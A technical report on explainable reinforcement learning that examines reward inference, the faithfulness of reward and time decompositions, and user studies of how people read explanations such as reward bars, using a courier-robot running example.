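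A switching model with a "charging" mode followed by a "delivery" mode can predict both actions almost perfectly. Its log-likelihood is higher by up to ln 4 (about 1.39) on every trip, and it will also score higher on held-out trips. The observer would probably report that the robot pursued charging first and then delivery. But charging earns no reward, and the reward function never changed. If the recordings included the battery level, steps 2 and 3 would be different states, and one fixed reward would explain the whole route.

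The way these models plan encourages the same mistake. They compute each mode's Q-values as if its reward will last for ever, and Ashwood and colleagues likewise treat the weights at each time step as permanent. In such a model, an agent can't charge in one mode so that it can make a delivery in another. If the model puts charging and delivery in separate modes, it has to give charging its own reward.

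Some published modes may be steps towards a single goal. Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of robot arms moving objects and found four modes: approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. They take their results to suggest that both biological and artificial agents switch goals, although people were steering the arms. Putting a cup on a shelf requires approaching it, grasping it and carrying it, so an agent rewarded only for getting the cup onto the shelf would go through the same sequence.

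The same question applies to the mice. A mouse that values water equally all night still has a reason to leave a port that will stay dry for 90 seconds. Ke and colleagues compared their switching models with a single reward that depends only on the present, but not with one that also depends on the past. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) offers a way to infer such a reward as a reward machine, which is a reward function with a small memory of past events.

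For a trained policy with no memory of its own, a fixed reward is always enough if the observer records everything the policy receives as input. Ashwood and colleagues use a "soft" Q-value that obeys

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}\right]$$

If the reward is $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and *Q* equals the same thing, the sum adds up the probabilities of all actions, which is 1, and its logarithm is 0. The equation then holds, and the Boltzmann rule returns exactly the policy we started with. This works for any policy that gives every action some chance. The reward explains nothing because it only restates the behaviour, but its existence means we can never prove from a recording of such an agent alone that its reward changed. Several rewards may still describe the behaviour more simply than this one does.

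### Telling a means from a goal

With a full battery, only a robot that pursued charging for its own sake would still visit the charger. A robot that charges in order to deliver would skip it, but so would one rewarded for charging only when its battery is low. To distinguish these two, we can keep the battery low and put the customer next door, so the robot can't run out of power on the way. We could also make the charger visibly out of order. A robot that charges in order to deliver should skip the charger in both cases. These tests work best in situations that the robot met in training, because a network may behave oddly in unfamiliar ones.

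Ordinary trips can help too if they cover a range of battery levels. The courier switches from the direct route to the charger when the risk of a flat battery on the direct route reaches about 14.5%. With no delivery reward, it would switch at about 8%. An observer who knew the other two rewards could work out the delivery reward from this switching point. Without them, the switching point gives only one equation for two unknown ratios, so the observer would also need trips over other distances. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining recordings from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

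To show a real change of goal, we would need two moments at which the agent has the same input and the same memory but acts differently, by more than its usual randomness. A frozen policy can't do this, and a mouse can appear to only because nobody has recorded how thirsty it is.

### Checking the answer on artificial agents

Artificial agents provide the clearest test of these methods because their true rewards can be known, unlike a mouse's. In the simulations above, the researchers chose the rewards and calculated the agents' behaviour from them. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) goes a little further, testing its method on a multi-task gridworld and Lunar Lander, both with known reward structure, before applying it to mice. However, inferring rewards from the learned behaviour patterns is practical only in discrete environments, so the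 paper checks the inferred rewards in its discrete experiments and not on Lunar Lander.

When the reward inferred from a trained network's behaviour differs from the training reward, the method may have failed, or the network may have learned to pursue something else. On the CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin, for example, IRL would probably infer a reward for reaching the right-hand end, which would describe the policy well but would not match the training reward. It is therefore better to test a method first on agents whose best policy we can calculate exactly.

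In the four groups' simulations, the agent's goal changes, so the results show that the methods can detect a real change but not how often they report a change that didn't happen. An experiment in a small grid world would be enough to measure this. The agent would have one fixed reward and a battery to charge, and the observer would not see the battery level. The experimenter would count the goals that the method reports, then repeat the fit with the battery level included to see whether the charging goal disappears.

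## Checking that a split is faithful to the policy

An observer who has only recordings of an animal can't look up its true reward. With a trained agent, we usually have the reward function, the network and a simulator, so we can test an explanation directly. For a split of the Q-value, four questions matter:

1. Do the parts add up to the agent's Q-value?
2. Do they predict what happens when the policy runs?
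3. Would the agent choose differently without a given part?
4. Does the network that picks the actions use the quantity on the chart?

A split can add up perfectly and predict badly. It can also predict well and have nothing to do with how the agent chose.

### Adding up the parts

One way to check a split is to compare its sum with the Q-value on which the agent acts, or with the critic's total for an actor-critic agent, for every available action in a sample of states. A split by reward type is summed over its component values, and a split by time over the entries for each future step plus everything later. A gap often means that the split leaves something out, such as a crash penalty or a bonus for acting unpredictably. It can also mean that the component values were fitted afterwards and the agent's own estimate is wrong.

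Passing this test shows very little, because it can't fail if the agent computes its total by adding up its component outputs. The test also misses errors that cancel out. For example, adding 5 to the delivery value of the courier robot's charger route and subtracting 5 from its battery value gives 22.71 for delivery, −5 for the battery and −4.69 for movement, which still add up to 13.03. But compared with the direct route, the delivery difference rises from 2.41 to 7.41, and the battery difference falls from 4.86 to −0.14. The main reason for the detour has changed from the battery to delivery, although both routes' totals are the same as before.

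Checking each part against its possible range catches some of these errors. The battery can only lose points, so this check would catch a battery value of +5, but it would miss an incorrect value of −5.

Another test is to compare each component value with that type's reward at the current step plus the discounted component value of the next state. The two should agree on average. Suppose the network overestimates delivery by 5 throughout the trip. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two differ by only 0.5 at most steps, because the next state's value contains the same error, discounted to 4.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, they differ by 0.05, which is easy to miss. At the last step, the robot receives 30 and the network predicts 35, so the full error of 5 is visible. The best steps to check are therefore those just before an episode ends.

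### Comparing predictions with rollouts

Rollouts can both estimate component values and test them one by one. From each test state, many rollouts follow the policy as usual, and many others take the alternative action first and then follow the policy. The average amount of each reward type, or the average reward at each step, can then be compared with the predictions. The test states should include rare ones where a mistake would be serious.

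Forcing the alternative action matters because each comparison includes an action the agent doesn't take. In Ruggeri and colleagues' taxi experiment, most of the largest errors were for such actions. The rollouts must also come from the policy in use. In Temporal Reward Decomposition, for instance, predictions from the retrained students could be accurate for the students but wrong for their teachers.

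The number of rollouts needed depends on how close the options are in value. On the courier's direct route, a run is worth 18.43 if the parcel arrives and −18.91 if the battery runs flat. After 100 rollouts, the average has a standard error of about 1.7, which is enough to confirm that the charger leads by about 5.80. On the trip with a 15% risk of a flat battery, the lead is only 0.20, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 18,000 rollouts.

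If the predictions match, the chart correctly shows the consequences of each action in the states tested, but the agent may still have chosen for other reasons. In CliffWorld, for example, the agent kept walking into a wall because its gold value was wrong, and a chart of accurate values would have hidden that error.

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, report accuracy figures for a split into task reward and safety risk. They train two critics for a finished policy that steers an agent past obstacles to a goal. One predicts task reward and the other predicts violations of a safety constraint, such as collisions. (As printed, the risk critic's training formula leaves out the collisions, so a network that always outputs zero would fit it perfectly.) They then group similar states, average both values within each group, and draw the policy as a graph. To measure fidelity, they run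 each of several agents for about 2,000 steps, compare the graph with what they observe, and report the normalised root mean squared errors.

| Agent | Actions that match the graph | Error in risk | Error in task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| No safety method, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL safety policy | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| RRL-MF safety policy | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
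| SQRL, trained on task and safety together | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The attack forces the agent to take harmful actions at risky moments. In their introduction, Shefin and colleagues claim an error of less than 33.5% in estimating risk, even under attack, but only one of the five rows has an error that low. They describe the reference values only as those "produced by the agent's policy". If those values come from the critics, the error measures what averaging over similar states loses, and it could be low even if a critic is badly wrong. Counting actual collisions in rollouts would show whether the risk estimates are accurate.

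Other researchers explain a simpler copy of the policy, such as a decision tree, and use "fidelity" for how closely the copy's actions match the policy's. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) make such copies of game-playing agents. One of their three Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout its recorded runs, so a copy that always outputs that action would match it in every recorded state. *ORCAID* (2026), which imitates policies with sets of rules, warns that small deviations can build up until the copy follows a different trajectory. Anyone who explains a copy should therefore run it through whole episodes as well as compare single actions.

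### Leaving out a part

To find out whether a choice depends on a reward type, we can leave out its component value when the agent chooses and see whether the choice changes. Leaving out the battery reduces the charger's lead to 0.94 without reversing it. This table adds the other cases, and the last row changes the world instead of the values:

| Change | Direct | Via the charger | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
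| None | 7.23 | 13.03 | Charger |
| Leave out the battery value | 12.09 | 13.03 | Charger |
| Leave out the delivery value | −8.08 | −4.69 | Charger |
| Leave out both | −3.22 | −4.69 | Direct |
| The battery can't run flat | 18.43 | 13.03 | Direct |

Either battery or delivery alone can outweigh the extra movement, so each is sufficient for this choice and neither is necessary. The robot goes straight to the customer only if we leave out both.

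The last row shows how much of the battery risk appears under delivery, since a flat battery also prevents the delivery. Removing the risk raises the value of the direct route by 11.20. Only 4.86 of that appears in the battery component, while 6.56 appears under delivery, and a slightly longer average trip reduces the total by 0.22. The battery bar therefore shows less than half of the battery's full effect. To measure the effect of an event, we have to change the event in the simulator, because removing its penalty leaves its other consequences in place.

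The agents in *xSRL* have the same leak, because a collision ends the episode and forfeits the remaining task reward. An agent trained on task reward alone can therefore learn to avoid obstacles, and its task value already includes part of the risk. The risk critic was added after the agent had learned to act, so it did not shape the agent's policy. Shefin and colleagues also use this critic as a safety shield, which replaces any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The risk value therefore does affect which actions a shielded agent takes when the threshold is exceeded.

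### Retraining without a reward

To find out what would happen if the reward function had no battery penalty, a designer has to train a new agent without it. That agent can behave differently from the original agent with the battery value left out at decision time.

Suppose the courier robot can collect a small crate for 5 points, which ends the trip, or drive on to a junction, where it can either deliver a parcel for 10 points or collect a large crate for 8. We ignore movement and discounting. The trained robot drives on and delivers. If we leave out the delivery reward when we value the first choice, driving on is worth 0, because the trained robot would still deliver the parcel and collect no crate. The small crate then looks better, but a robot retrained without the delivery reward would drive on and collect the large crate.

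Leaving out the value correctly shows that delivery tipped the trained robot's choice, but it only re-scores the old behaviour.

The answer can also vary from state to state. A courier robot retrained without the battery penalty would still go to the charger on the last trip of the day, when the risk of a flat battery is 30%. But it would switch to the charger only once the risk passed about 25.6%, whereas the original robot switches at about 14.5%, so the two would take different routes on a trip with a 20% risk. Someone who tested only the last trip would wrongly conclude that the penalty makes no difference.

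Retraining without a reward also has practical problems. Two networks trained on the same rewards can behave differently, so we need several runs with the reward and several without it. Removing a shaping reward might stop an agent from learning to land a rocket at all. That would show that the reward helped the agent learn, but not that it determines the trained agent's actions.

An actor-critic agent's policy network picks actions without using the critic's output, so there may be no component to leave out at decision time. One option is to train a copy of the policy network a little further on the critic's total minus one component, and see how its actions change. MacGlashan and colleagues' influence measure estimates the result of one small training step of this kind.

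### Randomising the steps that matter

Researchers have tested explanations of when an agent's actions matter by interfering with those actions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, trained a model to predict an episode's final reward and to show which time steps contributed most to it. To test such a ranking, one might change the actions at the important steps of a recording and replay the rest. But a changed action leads to different states, where the remaining recorded actions no longer make sense. They therefore used this procedure:

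1. Take the top-ranked steps of an episode and find the longest unbroken stretch among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that stretch.
3. Take random actions until the stretch ends.
4. Let the policy finish the episode, and measure how much the final reward has changed.

The fidelity score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

where *l* is the length of the stretch, *T* is the length of the episode, *d* is the change in reward and $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change. A low score is good, because it means that a short stretch made a big difference. If 10 random steps in a 100-step game change the reward by half of the maximum, the score is −1.61 with natural logarithms.

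*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same test but reverses the sign, so a high score in its charts is good.

The formula is undefined when the reward doesn't change, which must happen often in games where the only rewards are 0 and 1, so the code needs a way to handle that case. The formula also tests only one stretch of steps, even if the important moments are scattered through the episode, as they would be in a long rally. When an explanation's top steps are scattered, its longest stretch is shorter, which improves its score. For the same change in reward, a 2-step stretch scores 1.61 better than a 10-step one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would use several stretches.

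To find important steps, *StateMask* trains a second network, the mask, to replace the agent's actions with random ones as often as possible without changing the agent's expected total reward. The important steps are those where the mask keeps the agent's action. Across ten games, the masked agents' average rewards differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average, and by 14.98% in the worst case, the card game DouDizhu. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this as the dual of the fidelity test, since random actions at unimportant steps should change little.

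*StateMask* had the best fidelity scores in all ten games. However, its training objective closely resembles the test, since both randomise actions and measure the reward, and this gives it an advantage over methods built for other purposes. *RICE* (2024) later reported similar fidelity with much faster training.

The comparison with value predictions is more useful for someone who reads splits over time. In an attack on a Pong agent, the researchers forced random actions on 10% of the steps. The agent's winning rate fell by 84.9 percentage points when they used *StateMask* to choose the steps, but by only 0.4 when they chose the steps with the highest predicted value. Choosing the steps with the largest gap between the best action's Q-value and the average gave a fall of 36.2. A high value is a prediction that the agent will do well, perhaps because it has just played a shot that its opponent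 can't reach, and its next action may then hardly matter. The difference between methods was smaller elsewhere. In StarCraft II, the winning rate fell by 83.0 points with *StateMask* and by 77.3 with the highest values (standard deviations 7.2 and 5.7).

These scores show that an agent's actions mattered during a stretch, but not whether they mattered for delivery or for the battery. An easy extension is to record how much each type of reward changes after the random actions. If the label "mainly avoiding a flat battery" is right for a phase, random actions in that phase should lead to more flat batteries. Cheng and colleagues also point out that their method can miss important steps whose good and bad effects on the final reward cancel out.

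### One explanation, different verdicts

Even a careful choice of test doesn't give a single verdict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare criteria for explanations of prediction models. They show that, for any two of the following three, there are cases where each prefers the explanation that the other rejects:

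- Sufficiency: if the model receives only the features named in the explanation, does it still give the same output?
- Comprehensiveness: if those features are missing, does the model's support for that output fall?
- Infidelity: how far do the changes predicted by the explanation differ from the changes observed? This is an average squared error over a chosen set of changes to the input.

The courier example shows how this can happen with reward types. The robot's choice scores 1 if it goes to the charger and 0 if it goes direct. The explanation "battery" gets the best possible sufficiency result, because the battery value alone gives a score of 1. It gets the worst possible comprehensiveness result, because the score is still 1 without the battery value. The explanation "battery and delivery" gets the best possible result on both.

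This disagreement disappears if we score the size of the charger's lead instead. The lead is a plain sum, so a set of types that accounts for more of it does better on both criteria. But infidelity still depends on what we change. According to the chart, removing the battery's contribution reduces the lead by 4.86. If we leave out the component value, the lead falls by exactly that amount, so the error is 0. If we make a flat battery impossible, the lead falls by 11.20 and the squared error is about 40.

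Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight criteria in a common form and argue that none is correct for every use. An explanation such as "battery" can mean that the battery was enough to produce the choice or that the choice depended on it, and the right test depends on which meaning its users need. Their main example is the notice in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and ranks the reasons by their share of the difference in score. A different reference applicant could give different reasons, just as a different alternative action could in the courier example.

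Their analysis doesn't cover reinforcement learning or tests that involve retraining, so it applies to reward splits only by analogy. It still gives good reason to distrust a claim of "high fidelity" that doesn't specify the measure. In the works above, the phrase can refer to matching actions, accurate values or a large change in reward after random actions, and a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on the others.

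### What the acting network uses

When an agent acts on the sum of its component values, the values on the chart do affect its choice, but we may still be wrong about where they come from. For example, Lu and colleagues' Gopher agent had a hole-filling value that seemed to depend on the scoreboard. Highlighting on the scoreboard only suggests this dependence. We can test it by changing the displayed score and seeing whether the value changes.

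In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested explanations based on three types of saliency map in Atari games. They had found that published explanations of this kind were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They turned the explanations into hypotheses about objects in the game, then tested what would happen if those objects were different. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it. Saliency maps for individual reward types and future steps need to be tested the same way before anyone relies on them.

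In an actor-critic agent, the critic and the policy network can depend on different things. The other three checks can easily miss this, as they would have with Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Coins were the only source of reward, so the split had only one part, which had to equal the total. The coin was always at the end of the training levels, so rollouts on them would have matched an accurate critic. An agent retrained without the coin reward would have had nothing to learn from and would have behaved completely differently. That difference would show that the coin reward produced a policy that runs to the right, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the policy depends on coins.

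Moving the coin exposed the mismatch and showed that the critic's high values were associated with the end of the level, not with the coin. But a more accurate critic would not have solved the problem. If the researchers had retrained it on levels with the coin in random places, it could have learned to predict when the agent would reach the coin by chance. The chart would then have shown an accurate expected coin reward for a policy that was still not looking for coins.

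Changing the input in this way tests what the whole network responds to, but researchers can also change the network's activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations, to predict where the agent would later move and which way it would push the boxes. A probe can succeed even if the agent doesn't use the information it reads, so they also changed the activations in the directions that the probes had found. This could steer the agent onto a different route, which is evidence that its actions depend on an internal plan.

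The same method could test a claim about the courier's priorities. We could train a probe to read the expected battery penalty from the policy network's activations, change the activations to raise that reading, and see whether the courier turns towards the charger. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction would serve as a control, because any large change might alter the route.

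A successful probe might have found only the battery level, which usually goes with the expected penalty. To separate the two, we could test states where the battery is low but the customer is next door, so the expected penalty is zero. A failed probe wouldn't prove that the network lacks the information, since the network might hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The studies of reward decomposition described so far don't report an intervention of this kind on the network that picks the actions.

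### Agents with known priorities

The most direct test of a method is to apply it to agents whose priorities we already know, and see whether it recovers them. No human reader is necessary:

1. Train several agents in the same environment with different priorities.
2. Confirm from their behaviour that the priorities differ. The reward function alone is not enough, as CoinRun shows.
3. Produce an explanation of each agent in the same set of states, without labels.
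4. Write a fixed rule that predicts from each explanation what the agent will do in new situations, or which of the known priorities it has.
5. Compare the predictions with the truth, and with those of a rule that sees only the agent's actions.

Step 5 matters because the actions alone may be enough to find the answer. If one robot always visits the charger and another never does, people can tell them apart without a chart.

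The original courier and the one retrained without a battery penalty would make a good pair. They take the same route on the last trip of the day, but their component values differ, with a battery difference of 4.86 for the original and 0 for the retrained one. Given a faithful split and the robot's current risk, the rule should be able to predict that they will take different routes when the risk is 20%.

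The set should also contain agents that have the same priorities but whose charts might look different. One could have all its rewards multiplied by ten, and another could have potential-based shaping. If the rule gives these agents different priorities, its output depends on how the designer wrote the reward. The set should also include an agent that visits the charger for its own sake, to test whether the method can distinguish this from charging in order to deliver.

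Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether splits by reward type or by future step identify an agent's priorities. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared component values with exact ones, and Lin and colleagues compared learned reward types with the true ones, but these comparisons only test whether the numbers are right. Septon and colleagues gave agents different known priorities but asked people to identify them, so a wrong answer could be due to either the explanation or the reader.

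## Testing whether people read the explanation correctly

A chart can pass every check of faithfulness and still mislead its reader about the agent. Someone who takes the longest bar on the courier robot's chart to be its priority will pick delivery and overlook the battery, the largest reason for the detour. A chart of differences avoids that mistake, but readers may mistake its battery bar of +4.86 for points the robot will gain, when it is a penalty the robot expects to avoid.

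*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people benefit from an explanation that is correct by construction. The study used a classification task, not reinforcement learning. Its 200 participants saw wavy curves, each with a highlighted stretch, and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. A peak in the right stretch meant one class and a valley meant the other. Participants had to work out this rule from 20 practice curves with feedback, then classified 20 more without feedback.

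Many people misread the explanation even when it was perfect. When the highlight covered exactly the right stretch, people averaged 69.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some did very well, but others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 people in this group could describe what the AI was looking for. When the highlight overlapped the right stretch by only 70%, the average fell to 54.4% and nobody scored above 75%.

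### What to ask people

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation, not just ask what they think of it. The first four tasks in this table come from that paper, and the last comes from studies by Septon and colleagues. The courier examples were added for this report.

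| Task | Question about the courier | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Which way will it turn at this junction? | Often easy to guess, and says little about long episodes |
| Predict the next sub-goal | Is it heading for the charger or the customer? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Identify the overall goal | Which of these four reward functions did it train on? | Requires several trained agents |
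| Find a change that alters the action | At what battery level would it go straight to the customer? | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |
| Rank priorities | Does the battery or movement matter more to it? | "Matter" has several meanings |

Asking people to predict the agent's next action is the easiest test to set up, but it can fail to show whether they understand the agent's goals. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its action in various states. Anyone who follows the branches correctly gets the right answer, even without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve.

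Sub-goals better suit someone who wants to know what an agent is working towards and when. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal and suggest that researchers may have to label states by hand. A simpler option is to list some events, ask participants which will happen first, and check their answers with rollouts. Researchers then don't have to decide whether charging is really one of the courier's goals, because the correct answer depends only on whether it charges before it delivers.

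Tests that ask readers to identify an agent's overall goal usually score answers against the reward function. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but ran past it, so a reader who correctly said it was trying to reach the right-hand end would get no marks.

The answer key needs even more care for ranking questions. A participant could defend either delivery or the battery as the courier's top priority on its last trip of the day, so the question has to define "top priority".

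Repairing a faulty agent is a more demanding task. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to give a language model a faulty agent and one explanation method, then compare the repaired agent's score with the score the same model achieves without an explanation. One planned fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which a chart of rewards by future step should help expose. They predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by pointing to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They have no results yet, and a method that helps a language model may not help a person.

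### Reward bars in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each decision point. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. Its Q-value was the sum of six component values.

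Each person saw one of four versions of the interface: the game alone, the game with saliency maps, the game with reward bars, or the game with both. At each of 14 decision points, they predicted which object the agent would attack, and only then saw its choice and any explanation. The predictions therefore measured what people had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of concepts.

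People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, wrote significantly better descriptions than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086). Only the full interface, with both reward bars and saliency maps, gave a significant improvement over the game alone.

Some of the bars' advantage may come from how the researchers introduced them, which was as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". Participants' descriptions of the agent earned marks for saying that it maximises its score, with extra credit for mentioning future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score, 36 had seen the bars. They might have learned this from the bars or from the researchers' introduction.

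One finding is harder to explain this way. Eight people, a small minority, noticed that the agent expected penalties it had no reason to expect, and all eight had seen the bars. The bars showed large penalties for damaging friendly forts, even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend if it had another option. These penalties came from the Sarsa training rule, whose values included the random attacks the agent had made while exploring.

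The prediction results were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied greatly between decision points and did not improve over the session in any group. At four points, at least 75% of people who saw only the game were right, so an explanation could add little. At three others, people with the full interface did worst and those with only the game did best. One person with the full interface had trouble combining the information: "It was confusing all around to figure out the main factor." The full interface also added more time than the sum of what the bars and maps each added alone, and people using it ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for all the other groups combined.

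At one point, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and everyone who had only the reward bars predicted wrongly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health counted. They apparently predicted wrongly because a split by reward type doesn't show which features of the state the agent uses.

The researchers designed the game with few choices, so the results may not carry over to commercial strategy games. They also point out that 14 decisions may be too few to learn from.

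### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues trained four driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right, and three Pac-Man agents that favoured normal pills, power pills or ghosts. After screening, 127 people judged the driving agents and 159 judged the Pac-Man agents. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between the two.

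The study varied which moments from the agent's runs people saw and how the moments were shown. Some people saw randomly chosen moments, while others saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method for finding states where the choice of action matters a lot. The moments were shown either as short videos or as still images with reward bars.

Reward bars helped in both the driving environment (p-values between 0.014 and 0.018) and Pac-Man (p < 0.001). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars gave no significant benefit overall.

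HIGHLIGHTS seemed to add something when two priorities were close. One driver earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pac-Man agent had only slightly higher Q-values for ghosts than for normal pills. These are the shares of people who ranked each pair correctly:

| Moments shown | Driver, videos | Driver, reward bars | Pac-Man, videos | Pac-Man, reward bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
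| Random | 18% | 44% | 12% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% | 30% | 31% |

The gap between 44% and 55% is within the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals are 34% to 54% and 41% to 69%. With three possible answers, guessing would be right 33% of the time, so all four Pac-Man groups scored below chance on this pair. Even with reward bars, many people could not rank two close priorities.

In Pac-Man, the study's bar chart showed only the action the agent chose, so participants couldn't see how an alternative compared. They had to judge the agent's priorities from the lengths of the bars, which showed how much each reward type contributed to the expected return. One participant concluded that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills".

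This reading scored well partly because the researchers had used the same numbers to set the correct answers. They judged what each Pac-Man agent preferred by watching its actions and looking at its Q-values, which the bars show. They acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. Their agents also used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, whose component values can include rewards that the agent will never collect. The results are good evidence that people can read an agent's estimates off a chart, but weaker evidence that they can then tell what the agent will do.

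A later paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), tested whether it helps to show people what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Participants again judged which of two reward components an agent preferred, using reward decomposition, the alternative outcomes, or both. The paper reports that the combination worked better than either alone. That makes sense, because people can infer an agent's priorities from the outcomes it gives up.

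### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the only one of these studies to test a split over time. They trained a separate Ms. Pac-Man agent for each of four goals:

- Eat dots, at +1 each.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts, at +1 each.
- Survive, at +0.5 per time step.
- Lose a life quickly, at −0.5 per time step alive.

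One hundred people recruited online each used four kinds of explanation in random order. For each kind, they answered four questions about which goal an agent was pursuing, which gives 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident or very confident | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 271 of 400 | 57% | 3.56 |
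| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 of 400 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 220 of 400 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 of 400 | 24% | 3.23 |

(The two middle columns combine the top two confidence levels that the researchers report separately.)

The expected rewards came from Temporal Reward Decomposition and were shown as a graph with a short description in words. With this explanation, people identified the agent's goal 34.9% of the time overall, but one goal raised the average. They identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. Towers and colleagues point out that losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign alone.

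A simple calculation shows how far the sign can account for the results. Suppose a fraction *f* of answers used the sign correctly and then guessed among the remaining goals, while all other answers were blind guesses. The accuracy on the negative goal would be

$$f+\frac{1-f}{4}=0.505\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=0.34$$

On each positive goal, the first group would guess among three options and the second among four, for an accuracy of 0.34/3 + 0.66/4, or 27.8%. Overall accuracy would be 33.5%. The observed figures were about 30% and 34.9% respectively, and the gaps are small enough to be chance, though readers may have learned a little from the timing.

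A reader who knew the reward functions could have learned a lot from the timing. For an agent rewarded for surviving, the expected reward should be close to 0.5 at every step, giving a nearly flat line. Dots should produce larger and less regular rewards, and energy pills and ghosts rarer ones. Most people evidently didn't make these connections, and about half even missed the minus sign. Some said they found the explanations or the survey itself confusing. The study therefore shows that this presentation failed with this audience, and a better introduction might have helped.

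The next-action description reached 46.5% accuracy for the survival agent, but people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, whatever the agent was doing. They probably expected a game character to want to stay alive. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People did best with the videos, but these also show the agent playing. Since no group saw an ordinary recording, we can't tell how much the method of choosing a similar situation added.

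### What a test with named types would add

The reward summaries in this study showed the amounts and times of rewards but not what the rewards were for. Naming the rewards would raise the scores simply by giving away the answer. For example, if the first agent's chart were labelled "dots", everyone would pick "eat dots".

A fairer test would give every agent's chart the same rows, such as dots, energy pills, ghosts and lost lives, and show how many of each the agent expects at each future step. An agent that wants to survive will still eat some dots, so the reader would have to compare rows to find the goal. Four groups would then separate the effects of names and timing:

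| | One total for all 40 steps | A value for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Without names | Total reward only | The summaries that Towers and colleagues tested |
| With names | How much of each type | How much of each type, and when |

Some questions should require only the names, such as whether the agent expects more ghosts than dots. Others should require both the names and the timing, such as whether it will eat an energy pill before its next ghost. If people in the bottom-right group did no better on the second kind of question than people who saw only the totals, they would not be using the timing, and it could be removed from the chart.

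### Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy

Towers and colleagues found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy in the Ms. Pac-Man study, and people were often sure of wrong answers. With the reward summaries, confident answers were right 37% of the time, barely more than the average of 34.9%. With the next-action description, the 48 "very confident" answers were right only 20.8% of the time, below chance. Confidence rose with accuracy only for the videos, though not among the few answers at the lowest confidence level.

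People's ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to whether they had read them correctly. They rated their understanding of the next-action description almost as high as that of the videos, although they gave nearly twice as many right answers with the videos. In Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man study, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos were about as satisfied as those who saw reward bars, but ranked the agent's priorities less accurately.

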